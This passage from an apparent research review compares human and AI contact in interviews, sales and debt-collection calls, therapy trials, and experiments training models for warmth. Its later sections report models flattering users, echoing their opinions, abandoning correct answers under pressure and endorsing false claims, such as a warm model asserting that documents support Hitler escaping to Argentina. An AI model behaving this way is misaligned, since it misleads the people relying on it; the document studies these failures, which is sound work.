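Half of the AI's interviews touched on at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Applicants assigned to the AI were also less likely to report feeling discriminated against because of their gender (3.30% compared with 5.98%), although only 22 people in the human group reported this. For someone who wants a fair interview and a quick answer, these advantages may well outweigh a less natural conversation.

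### Sales calls and debt collection

Unlike the applicants, people who receive a sales call or a demand for money usually don't want the conversation. In two trials of such calls, they responded much worse to a machine.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a call from a chatbot or a human worker offering to renew a loan on attractive terms. When customers did not know that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7% compared with the undisclosed chatbot.

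This experiment tested an AI label with money at stake, and the effect was far larger than the typical fall in empathy ratings. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Mild dislike of a machine can lead a customer to end the call, but it might lower a study participant's rating by half a point. Disclosure did less damage when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before. The effect of prior experience suggests that the penalty could shrink as people become familiar with AI, at least for a routine offer that benefits the customer.

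Collecting debts is harder because the caller asks for a sacrifice. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied an online lender in China that randomly split a group of late borrowers in two. Humans phoned one half from the second day after the missed payment. AI phoned the other half until humans took over on the sixth day. Choi and colleagues do not report whether the AI callers disclosed that they were AI, but the synthetic voice was easy to recognise as not human.

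They measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount, giving slightly less weight to money that arrived late. By the fifth day, the AI was 12 percentage points behind human callers. Once humans took over, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments.

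A second comparison covers debts that humans never took over. The lender had AI callers keep nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining, but passed slightly larger ones to humans within six days. Borrowers just below and just above the threshold should otherwise be very similar. The AI's shortfall reached 9 percentage points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year. It lasted longest among borrowers with poor credit scores, who probably needed persuasion as well as a reminder.

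Promises may explain some of the gap. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay in the first call they answered if the caller was an AI, and those who promised an AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed of breaking it.

But the AI callers were also poor conversationalists. They worked from scripts, sorted each reply into one of seven broad categories, and ended the call if it fitted none of them, for example if the borrower yelled. The data come from 2021 to 2023, so the callers predate the voice agents in the hiring trial. AI callers that were better at conversation might have got many more promises.

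Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for the lasting damage. When borrowers first heard from a less effective human, such as an inexperienced caller, the shortfall disappeared within days. This suggests that something about the machine itself caused the damage, though its scripted calls may have annoyed people in ways that a novice's calls did not. To separate the two explanations, the lender would have needed to use the same AI with a voice that some borrowers took for human, as in the sales trial.

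This human advantage also differs from the one Perry describes. A human debt collector is effective partly because borrowers dislike letting a person down. That helps the lender, but many borrowers would probably rather hear from the machine. Work can stay with people because employers benefit from human contact, even when the person contacted does not want it.

### Jobs that people want to keep human

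Some people object to AI in certain jobs however well it performs. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how the school's Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants first judged whether AI should take over each job's core tasks given its current abilities. They then imagined an AI that outperformed humans at a much lower cost.

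A majority supported automation in 30% of occupations with current AI, and in 58% with better and cheaper AI. Most of the resistance therefore depended on how well the AI performed, and it could fade without any change in people's values.

To find the resistance that would remain, Friis and Riley used seven statements about whether AI in a job is inherently wrong. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) quotes one about feeling betrayed on learning that AI was doing the work. An occupation counted as morally off limits if its average score was clearly above the scale's midpoint. About 12% met this test. They include clergy, childcare workers and therapists, which fits the idea that people want to protect care, but *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (SUFE, 2026) also lists athletes and artists. People don't watch athletes for rapport, so the jobs may be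 on the list because people value having a human do them.

Each participant rated ten occupations, so each occupation had only about 25 raters. The overall pattern is more reliable than the position of any one job. Riley also warns that people could become less comfortable with automation once it is no longer hypothetical and more is at stake.

The survey also asked what should happen to an occupation, not what respondents would do themselves. Someone might think it wrong to replace therapists with AI and still confide in a chatbot. Such moral objections could still protect therapists' jobs if they led voters to support licensing rules, or led insurers to keep paying for human care.

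When deciding where AI is acceptable, people may distinguish between tasks within a job as well as between jobs. When Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI, one lecturer accepted it for finding the key points of a lecture but not for writing the whole lecture. If the same holds for care work, parents who would never leave a toddler with a machine might not mind it writing the nursery's newsletter.

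### What human contact costs

The economist Adam Ozimek makes a more general case for optimism in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. The group's accompanying podcast, *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), points to jobs that technology could in theory have replaced long ago but did not. Some restaurants still hire a pianist, for example, although recorded music has been good enough for decades. Improving the machine does not make it a closer substitute if customers are paying for the person.

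The argument shows that a premium on human contact can last, but not how common it will be. Switchboard operators and lift attendants also offered human contact, and customers did not pay enough to keep them. Whether a job survives depends on the size of the premium and on what else the customer has to give up. In simplified form, a person chooses the human when:

*H* > *Q* + *P* + *W*

Here *H* is what the person would pay to have a human instead of an equally good AI, *Q* is the value of any advantage in the AI's replies, *P* is the extra price of the human, and *W* is the cost of waiting for one. All four are measured in money.

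Suppose a woman who has lost her job thinks a counsellor and a chatbot would give equally good advice, but would pay $40 extra to talk to a person. The counsellor charges $90 and has no appointments for three weeks, so she uses the chatbot. If her insurer paid the fee and the counsellor could see her tomorrow, she would choose the counsellor. She has the same preference for people in both cases and could truthfully report it in a survey.

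Wenger and colleagues' participants paid nothing for either source and waited equally long for both, so *P* and *W* were zero. They chose the human somewhat more than half the time, which means *H* was larger than *Q*, as they judged it, in those choices. In the hiring trial, waiting counted against the human, and most applicants chose the AI. Rubin, Li and colleagues found that people would accept a long wait for a human reply, so *W* can be small when nothing is urgent. None of these studies charged people for choosing the human, which would be the most direct way to measure *H*.

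Sometimes no human is available, so a preference for humans can't affect the choice. Wenger suggested to Penn State that AI empathy may be most valuable in those cases.

Employers make a similar calculation. Counting only salaries, Choi and colleagues found that the AI callers were as cost-effective as humans for smaller debts but less so for larger ones. A business that follows such figures will reserve its human staff for cases where enough money is at stake to cover their pay. In care, the equivalent would be giving a chatbot to patients who can't afford a human therapist.

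AI could also increase what people spend on human contact. If it makes other goods cheaper, households will have more money for a music teacher or a carer. But care will still take as much time as it does now, and its price will tend to rise with wages elsewhere, so the people who gain least from AI may find human help harder to afford.

Employment figures alone would not show this. The number of counsellors could stay the same even if chatbots came to handle nine out of every ten conversations.

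## Trials with patients and clients

Clinical trials measure recovery more directly than ratings or choices do, because they track people's symptoms over weeks. Someone might prefer a human counsellor but recover just as well with a chatbot, or enjoy a chatbot's company without recovering at all. Most of the relevant trials concern psychotherapy, where researchers have long suspected that a good relationship with the therapist helps clients get better.

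### What the alliance predicts

To measure working alliance, researchers usually ask clients how much they agree with statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on" and "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare". The first could almost apply to a good workbook, but the second is hard to answer about a chatbot. A user might reject it because a program has no concern for anyone, or accept it because the chatbot writes as if it cared. The same score may therefore mean different things for a chatbot and a therapist.

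*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.278 squared). If both measures follow bell curves, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of clients with a below-average alliance. The correlation was almost the same (0.275) in 23 samples of people treated by internet, email, video or telephone, so it doesn't depend on meeting in person.

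Such a correlation does not prove that a good alliance helps people recover. Clients who are already improving may warm to their therapist, and people who trust others easily may both form good alliances and recover faster. Flückiger and colleagues partly tested these explanations in 66 studies that had adjusted for clients' initial condition and early progress. The adjustment reduced the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, but it could remove only the influences that researchers had measured. Flückiger and colleagues consider a direct experiment impossible because nobody could ethically assign patients to a bad relationship with their therapist.

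Chatbots make such an experiment more feasible. A developer could build two versions that teach the same techniques, one warm and one merely polite, and assign clients to them at random. None of the trials below did this.

Even if the whole correlation were causal, the effect would be modest. In the label experiments, people felt less heard, by about half a standard deviation, when they knew an AI had replied. A drop of that size in alliance would worsen outcomes by about 0.5 × 0.278 = 0.14 standard deviations. A simple two-group trial would need roughly 800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and trials of AI therapy so far have been much smaller.

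In *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026), a trial with distressed university students, those who perceived a stronger alliance with the agent used it more and improved more. This finding has the same problem as the human studies, because students who felt better may have credited the agent.

### Therabot

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College fine-tuned on mental health dialogues curated by experts. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested it with 210 American adults who had clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 immediate access and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four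 more.

The National Elf Service's independent appraisal, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, reports that after four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and 2.63 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Clinicians generally regard a fall of five points as meaningful. At four weeks, Therabot users also did better than the waiting list by 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns.

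Users rated their alliance with Therabot at 3.59 out of 5 on average, which Heinz and colleagues describe as comparable to ratings of human therapists. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) made a similar claim about trust and communication. The trial did not assign anyone to a human therapist, so the comparison is with outpatients in earlier research, who may have had different problems and expectations. Ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27 points, so some users probably felt a strong alliance and others hardly any.

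The symptom results are also limited because the trial compared Therabot's users with people on a waiting list to estimate what would have happened without Therabot. People on the list improved about two-fifths as much as the users did in the first four weeks. This comparison cannot show whether a therapist would have done better. It also cannot show that rapport caused the rest of the users' improvement, because they also got therapeutic exercises, daily reminders and a reason to expect relief. People on the list knew that help was coming and may have put off seeking it elsewhere.

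This weakness is common in the field. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of trials. The review found a modest reduction in depressive symptoms, but also found that the trials had too many flaws to establish that the AI itself was responsible.

One way to test that is to compare a therapy chatbot with an ordinary one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. The groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety afterwards. Each group had only about 60 people, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. Still, it gives no sign that either chatbot helped much more than the passage of time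 and filling in questionnaires.

### AI and human feedback compared

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports the most informative comparison with humans, a Stockholm trial that divided adults with social anxiety into six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts and face the situations they avoid, and received written feedback on their homework about once a week. A human wrote the feedback for two of these groups and an AI wrote it for the other two. In each pair, the researchers told one group that the feedback came from a human and the other that it came from an AI. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was on a waiting list.

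The human feedback came from three psychologists and ten psychology students in their last term of clinical training. OpenAI models wrote the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist checked every message but never changed one.

| Group | People assigned | People who gave final scores | Average social anxiety before (0–68) | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 88 | 48 | 39.9 | 28.2 |
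| Human feedback | 88 | 48 | 40.4 | 24.2 |
| Course without feedback | 44 | 20 | 39.5 | 24.4 |
| Waiting list | 43 | 37 | 42.7 | 40.0 |

The raw averages favour human feedback by 4 points, but nearly half of the people who received feedback gave no final score. The main analysis, which also used the weekly scores of people who later dropped out, estimated a human lead of only 1.15 points (95% confidence interval from 5.91 points in favour of humans to 3.62 in favour of AI). When only those who finished were analysed, the human lead was 3.12 points.

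Before the trial, the researchers decided to count AI feedback as "non-inferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 3.32 points, or 0.3 standard deviations. They could not. The trial had stopped early with 263 people instead of the planned 480, which left it with little better than an even chance of meeting that criterion. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reported that social anxiety had "improved almost equally regardless of who provided the support". That is the most likely reading, but the data are also consistent with human feedback being better by half a standard deviation.

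The group without feedback did about as well as the people who received it, which makes the result harder to interpret. If feedback added nothing to the course, it wouldn't matter who wrote it. But so few people in this group gave final scores that a moderate benefit from feedback could have gone unnoticed. The group also did much better than the waiting list despite having nobody to form an alliance with, so a comparison with a waiting list provides little evidence about rapport.

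Hlynsson and colleagues cite evidence that human guidance in online therapy reduces symptoms slightly more than automated guidance and keeps more people in treatment. In their own study, people with a stronger alliance in one phase of the course had slightly lower anxiety in the next, while lower anxiety did not predict a stronger alliance. This fits the idea that alliance helps people improve, but the link was weak and would not have been statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

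### Whether the label affects recovery

An AI label might have a nocebo effect, for which there is a precedent in drug treatment. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study in which patients with social anxiety took the antidepressant escitalopram. Those who thought it was an active placebo responded at less than a third of the rate of those who knew what they were taking.

Before treatment, 74% of participants in Stockholm rated feedback from a human as more credible than feedback from AI. About half said they would prefer human feedback, and 13% preferred AI. But what the researchers told them about the source had no detectable effect on their symptoms or their ratings of alliance.

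The labels may not have been convincing, which weakens this apparently good result for chatbots. All participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them. At the end, they rated how sure they were of the source, from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those told "human" averaged only 46.5, and those told "AI" averaged 26.5. People who received AI feedback under a human label averaged 34.8, so many of them probably suspected the truth. When the researchers offered to reveal the source, only about 20% of participants wanted to know.

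The trial also suggests that people's misgivings about AI matter less once treatment starts than their initial ratings imply. Someone may have firm views on whether a machine should comment on their fears, but still find it harder to make a phone call they have been avoiding. It is a separate question whether the same holds for grief or abuse, where a client may want someone to hear what happened more than they want a set of exercises.

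### Live sessions scored as therapy

Trials that measure symptoms show whether people improved, but not how skilfully they were treated. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues measured skill with the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to score human therapists' sessions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that 65 university students with mild or moderate distress each had a 30-minute typed session with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and signalled when the chatbot should move from getting acquainted to working out the problem, then to trying a technique, and finally to closing the session.

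Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts. The chatbot reached the usual standard for competence, 40 points out of 66, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1. Human therapists in 18 earlier studies averaged 40.3, just above the standard, so roughly half of their sessions may have fallen short too.

The size of the human lead depended on which studies the researchers used. Across 17 studies, therapists led by 0.30 standard deviations. In the six high-quality studies, the lead was only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. In five medium-quality studies, the chatbot scored about half a standard deviation higher than therapists. Most of the human lead must therefore come from the remaining studies, presumably the weakest.

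The chatbot did better than human therapists at conveying empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but worse at identifying the beliefs behind a problem, guiding students to their own insights and fitting techniques to the individual. Suppose a student dreads giving presentations because her older brother used to mimic her stammer. A chatbot could sympathise warmly and suggest that she list the evidence for and against her fears without finding out about her brother.

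These results agree with the blind ratings of written replies, where AI also scored well for empathy. They also show that high empathy in a whole session does not guarantee equal therapeutic skill. Herbener also told Dolan that the scale may need to change for chatbots, because it was not designed to detect sycophancy. Sycophancy matters in therapy because a therapist sometimes has to challenge a client's belief.

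The comparison was indirect because the human scores came from other studies with different clients. Those scores were often based on recordings in which raters could hear the therapist's voice. The chatbot's raters also knew they were scoring an AI.

Studies comparing therapy sessions by AI and by humans have had mixed results. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that 75 mental health professionals read transcripts of one psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 treating the same role-played patient. The psychiatrist was rated very skilful by 43% of them, and ChatGPT by 16%. That model is now several generations old. In a 2026 trial by Limbic, a British company that makes AI for mental health care, 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one typed CBT session. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), Limbic's system delivered CBT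 better than both licensed therapists and ordinary language models. The system adds a specialised "cognitive layer" to a language model, so its lead over the ordinary models suggests that their weakness in technique can be fixed. However, Limbic was testing its own product, and high scores for one session do not show that clients recovered.

### Bodies, emergencies and responsibility

Typed sessions remove much of what a human therapist normally offers. The psychiatrist in the ChatGPT comparison used Zoom's chat window, without sound or video, so he could not hear the patient hesitate and the patient could not see concern on his face. A draw under these conditions does not imply a draw in a consulting room. "AI can't come and meet you and give you a hug," the psychologist Amit Goldenberg says in Sidik's *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (2026).

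A therapist's physical presence may matter less for symptoms than for comfort, though. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which online CBT with human guidance worked as well as in-person therapy for a wide range of conditions. A strong bond may not be essential either. According to *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI therapies for social anxiety, some patients can be more open with a machine even though their bond with it remains limited.

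Evidence from patients about medical chatbots is thinner than evidence from bystanders. Hlynsson and colleagues mention one exception, an app for people with cancer whose conversational agent followed fixed rules. Patients who agreed more with the app's goals and tasks were less distressed later. However, such agreement is the part of alliance that depends least on anyone caring, and patients who were coping well may have found the tasks easier to accept. The study also didn't compare the app with a doctor. A medical consultation requires skills that a CBT course does not, such as examining a painful abdomen or noticing that a patient who says he is fine has lost weight.

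The therapy trials were also short. Therabot's users had eight weeks with it, the Stockholm participants had nine weeks of roughly weekly messages, and Herbener's students had half an hour. A therapist who has known a client for three years may recognise the excuses that came before his last relapse. No chatbot in these trials had time to learn anything similar, so the trials may have missed both a human advantage that builds slowly and any harm from growing attached to a chatbot.

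The trials also left out most of the people in greatest danger. The Stockholm trial excluded anyone with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, and Herbener and colleagues excluded students in severe distress. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the results provide little evidence about emergencies, which can arise even in a screened group. At the end of the Stockholm trial, 11 participants reported suicidal thoughts.

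In the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them. They contacted users themselves 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. In Stockholm, a psychologist approved each message before the participant saw it. In both trials, therefore, someone with professional training was answerable for the AI's mistakes. A company that offered the same chatbot to a million users without such staff would be selling a treatment that neither trial tested.

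## Experiments that train models for warmth or approval

The clinical trials tested finished chatbots, but to find out whether warmth has drawbacks, researchers have to change how warm a model is and compare it with the original. The flat-Earth exchange in the first section came from an experiment of this kind, which is the best-known evidence that warmth makes models less accurate. In October 2026, another group challenged the explanation for its results.

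### The Oxford experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford fine-tuned GPT-4o, Qwen-32b, Mistral-Small and two sizes of Meta's Llama on real conversations rewritten in a warmer style. They selected 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 that users had held with ChatGPT, balancing them across types of request such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in them.

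They tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories, and medical exam questions reworded as if a relative were asking. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

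The researchers then added to each question a personal remark, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe, or both.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

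Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not reliably change the gap.

Sycophancy probably accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points for false beliefs, because warm models already made about 7 points more errors when the user stated no belief.

Some warm replies are evasive, and others endorse the user's false belief. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and says they think he did. The original model replies, "No, Adolf Hitler did not escape to Argentina or anywhere else." The warm model begins, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", and claims that declassified American documents support the idea.

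The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect than these averages, an increase in error rates of "+10 to +30 percentage points", and the paper never explains the range. It probably describes particular models under particular conditions. In a breakdown by model, the scale extends to a loss of 25 points for Qwen-32b but only 6 for GPT-4o. The press release by Rocher and colleagues gives the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which does not fit the results either, because the average relative increase was about 60%, equivalent to an error rate rising from 10% to 16%. An increase of 5 to 12 points summarizes the results better, though some models had much larger losses.

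### Four controls

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. They first tested whether fine-tuning had simply damaged the models, and found little sign of it. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

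The second was length, because warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models' replies, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

For the third control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same ShareGPT conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. This is the strongest evidence that warmth was responsible, because the cold models had also been fine-tuned on ShareGPT.

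The researchers also told three original models to be warm, without training them further. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning, but it still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs.

The researchers may have exaggerated the main result by excluding questions that a model declined to answer, except those on conspiracy theories. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the larger Llama declined medical questions 633 times before warmth training and 50 times after it. If the original model declined mostly hard questions, excluding them would make it look more accurate. The exclusions can't explain GPT-4o's medical errors, because its original and warm versions declined about equally often.

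The earlier version also includes a reply to a trivia question in which the warm Mistral-Small apologises for "the mix-up earlier", although there had been no mix-up. Besides warmth, fine-tuning may have taught the model habits from the middle of long conversations.

### The October 2026 reply

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Oxford experiment lacked a neutral baseline: models fine-tuned on the same conversations with the original replies. Further training can make a model worse at tasks that the new data does not exercise. The ShareGPT conversations used for training have many turns, while the tests use single questions, so training on them could reduce accuracy whatever the tone of the replies.

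To test this, Shi and colleagues prepared three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, nearly ten times as many conversations as the Oxford group used. The first kept ChatGPT's replies. The second used the Oxford group's instructions to make those replies warm. The third matched the tone to the topic, with direct answers to factual questions, firm corrections of mistakes, professional replies about medicine or law, and warmth for personal troubles. On each version, they trained three models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) apiece.

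The table averages their results for the three models. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Before training | Neutral | Warm | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (% correct) | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| Trivia (% correct) | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Medical questions (% correct) | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Honesty under pressure (%) | 50 | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| Does not echo the user's opinion (%) | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
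| Empathy in counselling replies (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

The warm models lost an average of 5.9 points on the three accuracy tests, close to the Oxford result, but the neutral models lost 6.3, so warmth explains almost none of the drop in accuracy for these models and this data.

This doesn't settle why the warm models at Oxford lost accuracy. If ShareGPT were the whole problem, the cold models should have lost accuracy too, and they mostly did not. Cold training may have taught the models to give short, direct answers, which suit factual tests, and this may have offset the damage from the data. Alternatively, the damage may depend on the model and the amount of training. Shi and colleagues used far more conversations and twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), and their models were much smaller than the three that the Oxford group trained to be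 cold. Testing neutral versions of those three larger models, trained exactly as the warm ones were, would distinguish these explanations.

The reply's own experiments suggest that warmth can sometimes reduce accuracy. They used instructions instead of further training, so the models could not have forgotten anything. With a prompt to be accurate and skip pleasantries, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74% on misconceptions and 55% on medical questions. Its scores fell to 58% and 43% with a prompt from the Oxford study to act as the user's "closest and most supportive friend".

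Another prompt told the same model to put emotional connection above everything else. It made the counselling replies equally empathetic but lowered scores by only about 7 points on misconceptions and 3 on medicine. Neither prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than 2.4 points on either test. Much of the drop in Llama's scores may therefore have come from acting like a close friend, with informal language and asides, rather than from expressing sympathy.

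Next, Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Training the models to be uniformly warm on this set lowered accuracy on the three tests by only about half a point on average. But all three models did worse on a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts its own earlier answers when a prompt pushes it to. Their scores fell from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. Training them to match their tone to the topic lowered honesty less and produced the largest improvement in resistance to users' opinions, from 3.7% to 9.6% for Llama. Llama still echoed the user more than 90% of the time.

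This second experiment has no neutral version, the same gap that Shi and colleagues identified in the Oxford study. Practice on similar questions may have raised accuracy enough to hide a loss caused by warmth. Warm training also had a weaker effect on empathy in counselling replies, where scores rose by 0.14 and 0.09 points for two models and fell by 0.39 for the third. On other automated measures, though, the warm models were usually the most empathetic.

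They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A second model scored the replies mainly for empathy. The trained model's counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%. Its mathematics and medicine scores showed no similar drop. The experiment was a single run with one model and again had no neutral comparison.

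Both groups found that fine-tuning a model on warm rewrites of ordinary chats can make it less accurate. This matters in practice because small companies may well build companion apps this way. It is now doubtful that warmth itself causes the loss in small models, and for larger models the evidence that it does comes mainly from the cold control.

The evidence on emotional users is also mixed. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to questions, their task-trained warm models lost about 2 points on the three accuracy tests, while the untrained models lost about 1. This did not directly repeat the Oxford test, because it did not use the ShareGPT-trained models. The reply also did not test factual questions on which the user states a wrong answer. Its sycophancy test used opinions, and the models echoed those so often before training that there was little room for an increase. The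 Oxford finding on false beliefs therefore still stands, though the same question about a neutral baseline applies to it.

### Agreeable characters

Developers can also change a chatbot's manner by giving it a character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They used a personality questionnaire to measure how agreeable each model made each character, then presented the models with 4,950 opinions and asked them to agree.

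In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more. The correlation reached 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the largest model it ran the other way, at −0.48. (The abstract gives a largest effect of 2.33 standard deviations, but the largest in the results table is 1.28.)

However, most models agreed with users less when playing a character than when acting as an ordinary assistant. Llama's average agreement score fell from 0.36 to 0.05, and 99% of its characters scored below the ordinary assistant. So a friendly character can be more sycophantic than a gruff one but less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy, because it measured agreement with opinions and used keywords to detect it.

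### Sympathy in place of help

A warm reply can also be accurate but leave out something important. Suppose someone has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. Advice to take time to process the news and lean on friends is kind, but it leaves out the need to apply for unemployment benefits today.

Ariel and Laban (2026) call this goal displacement in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. They wrote 230 scenarios and collected 4,134 replies from 18 models. To score a reply, raters ignored every purely supportive sentence and judged whether the rest still helped the person reach their stated goal, so an empathetic reply with practical advice passes.

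The scenarios designed to trigger the failure contained a fact that ruled out the obvious answer, such as a missed eligibility deadline, and half also included expressions of distress. Llama 3 8B failed 37.7% of these scenarios and GPT-4o failed 17.0%. Five models, including the newer GPT-5.4, failed none. This weakness has largely disappeared from leading models, though a cheap companion app may run on a smaller model.

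When people wanted only sympathy, some models made the opposite mistake and offered solutions. Mistral 7B did this in 41.9% of such cases. The seven leading models averaged 8.2%, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 22.9%.

Goal displacement overlaps little with sycophancy. For example, a chatbot can praise a bad business plan and still list every step needed to carry it out. In one set of 80 replies, human raters found that 28 were sycophantic and 6 showed goal displacement, with only 3 in both groups.

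Ariel and Laban also compared versions of one open model, OLMo-2, saved after successive stages of training. In scenarios that combined distress with a hard constraint, the model failed 52.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 13.8% of the time after preference training. Preference training made the model more useful here, so training for approval does not always produce comfort at the expense of substance.

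### What people's preferences reward

The approval model in the second section predicts flattery when raters often miss inaccuracies. The classic evidence on actual preferences is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study described pairs of replies in a public dataset using 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, but they also tended to prefer truthful replies.

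Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the question at Meta using three datasets. They distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement, since a chatbot that agrees with a correct claim is not being sycophantic.

| Dataset | More agreeable reply preferred | No difference in agreeableness | Less agreeable reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
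| HH-RLHF: paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment: raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of the preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

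But on moral and interpersonal claims that the graders considered wrong, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The Arena result fits the prediction that flattery does best when users are poor judges of the advice. The contrast with the other datasets suggests that developers can avoid some of this preference for agreement by choosing different raters and instructions.

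Even preferences this weak could matter at the scale of training. Developers also increasingly use models as judges in place of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points. Because the researchers chose these values for their likely effect, the result shows that grading instructions can increase sycophancy, but not how much a typical developer's instructions would. Values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

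### Training on users' reactions

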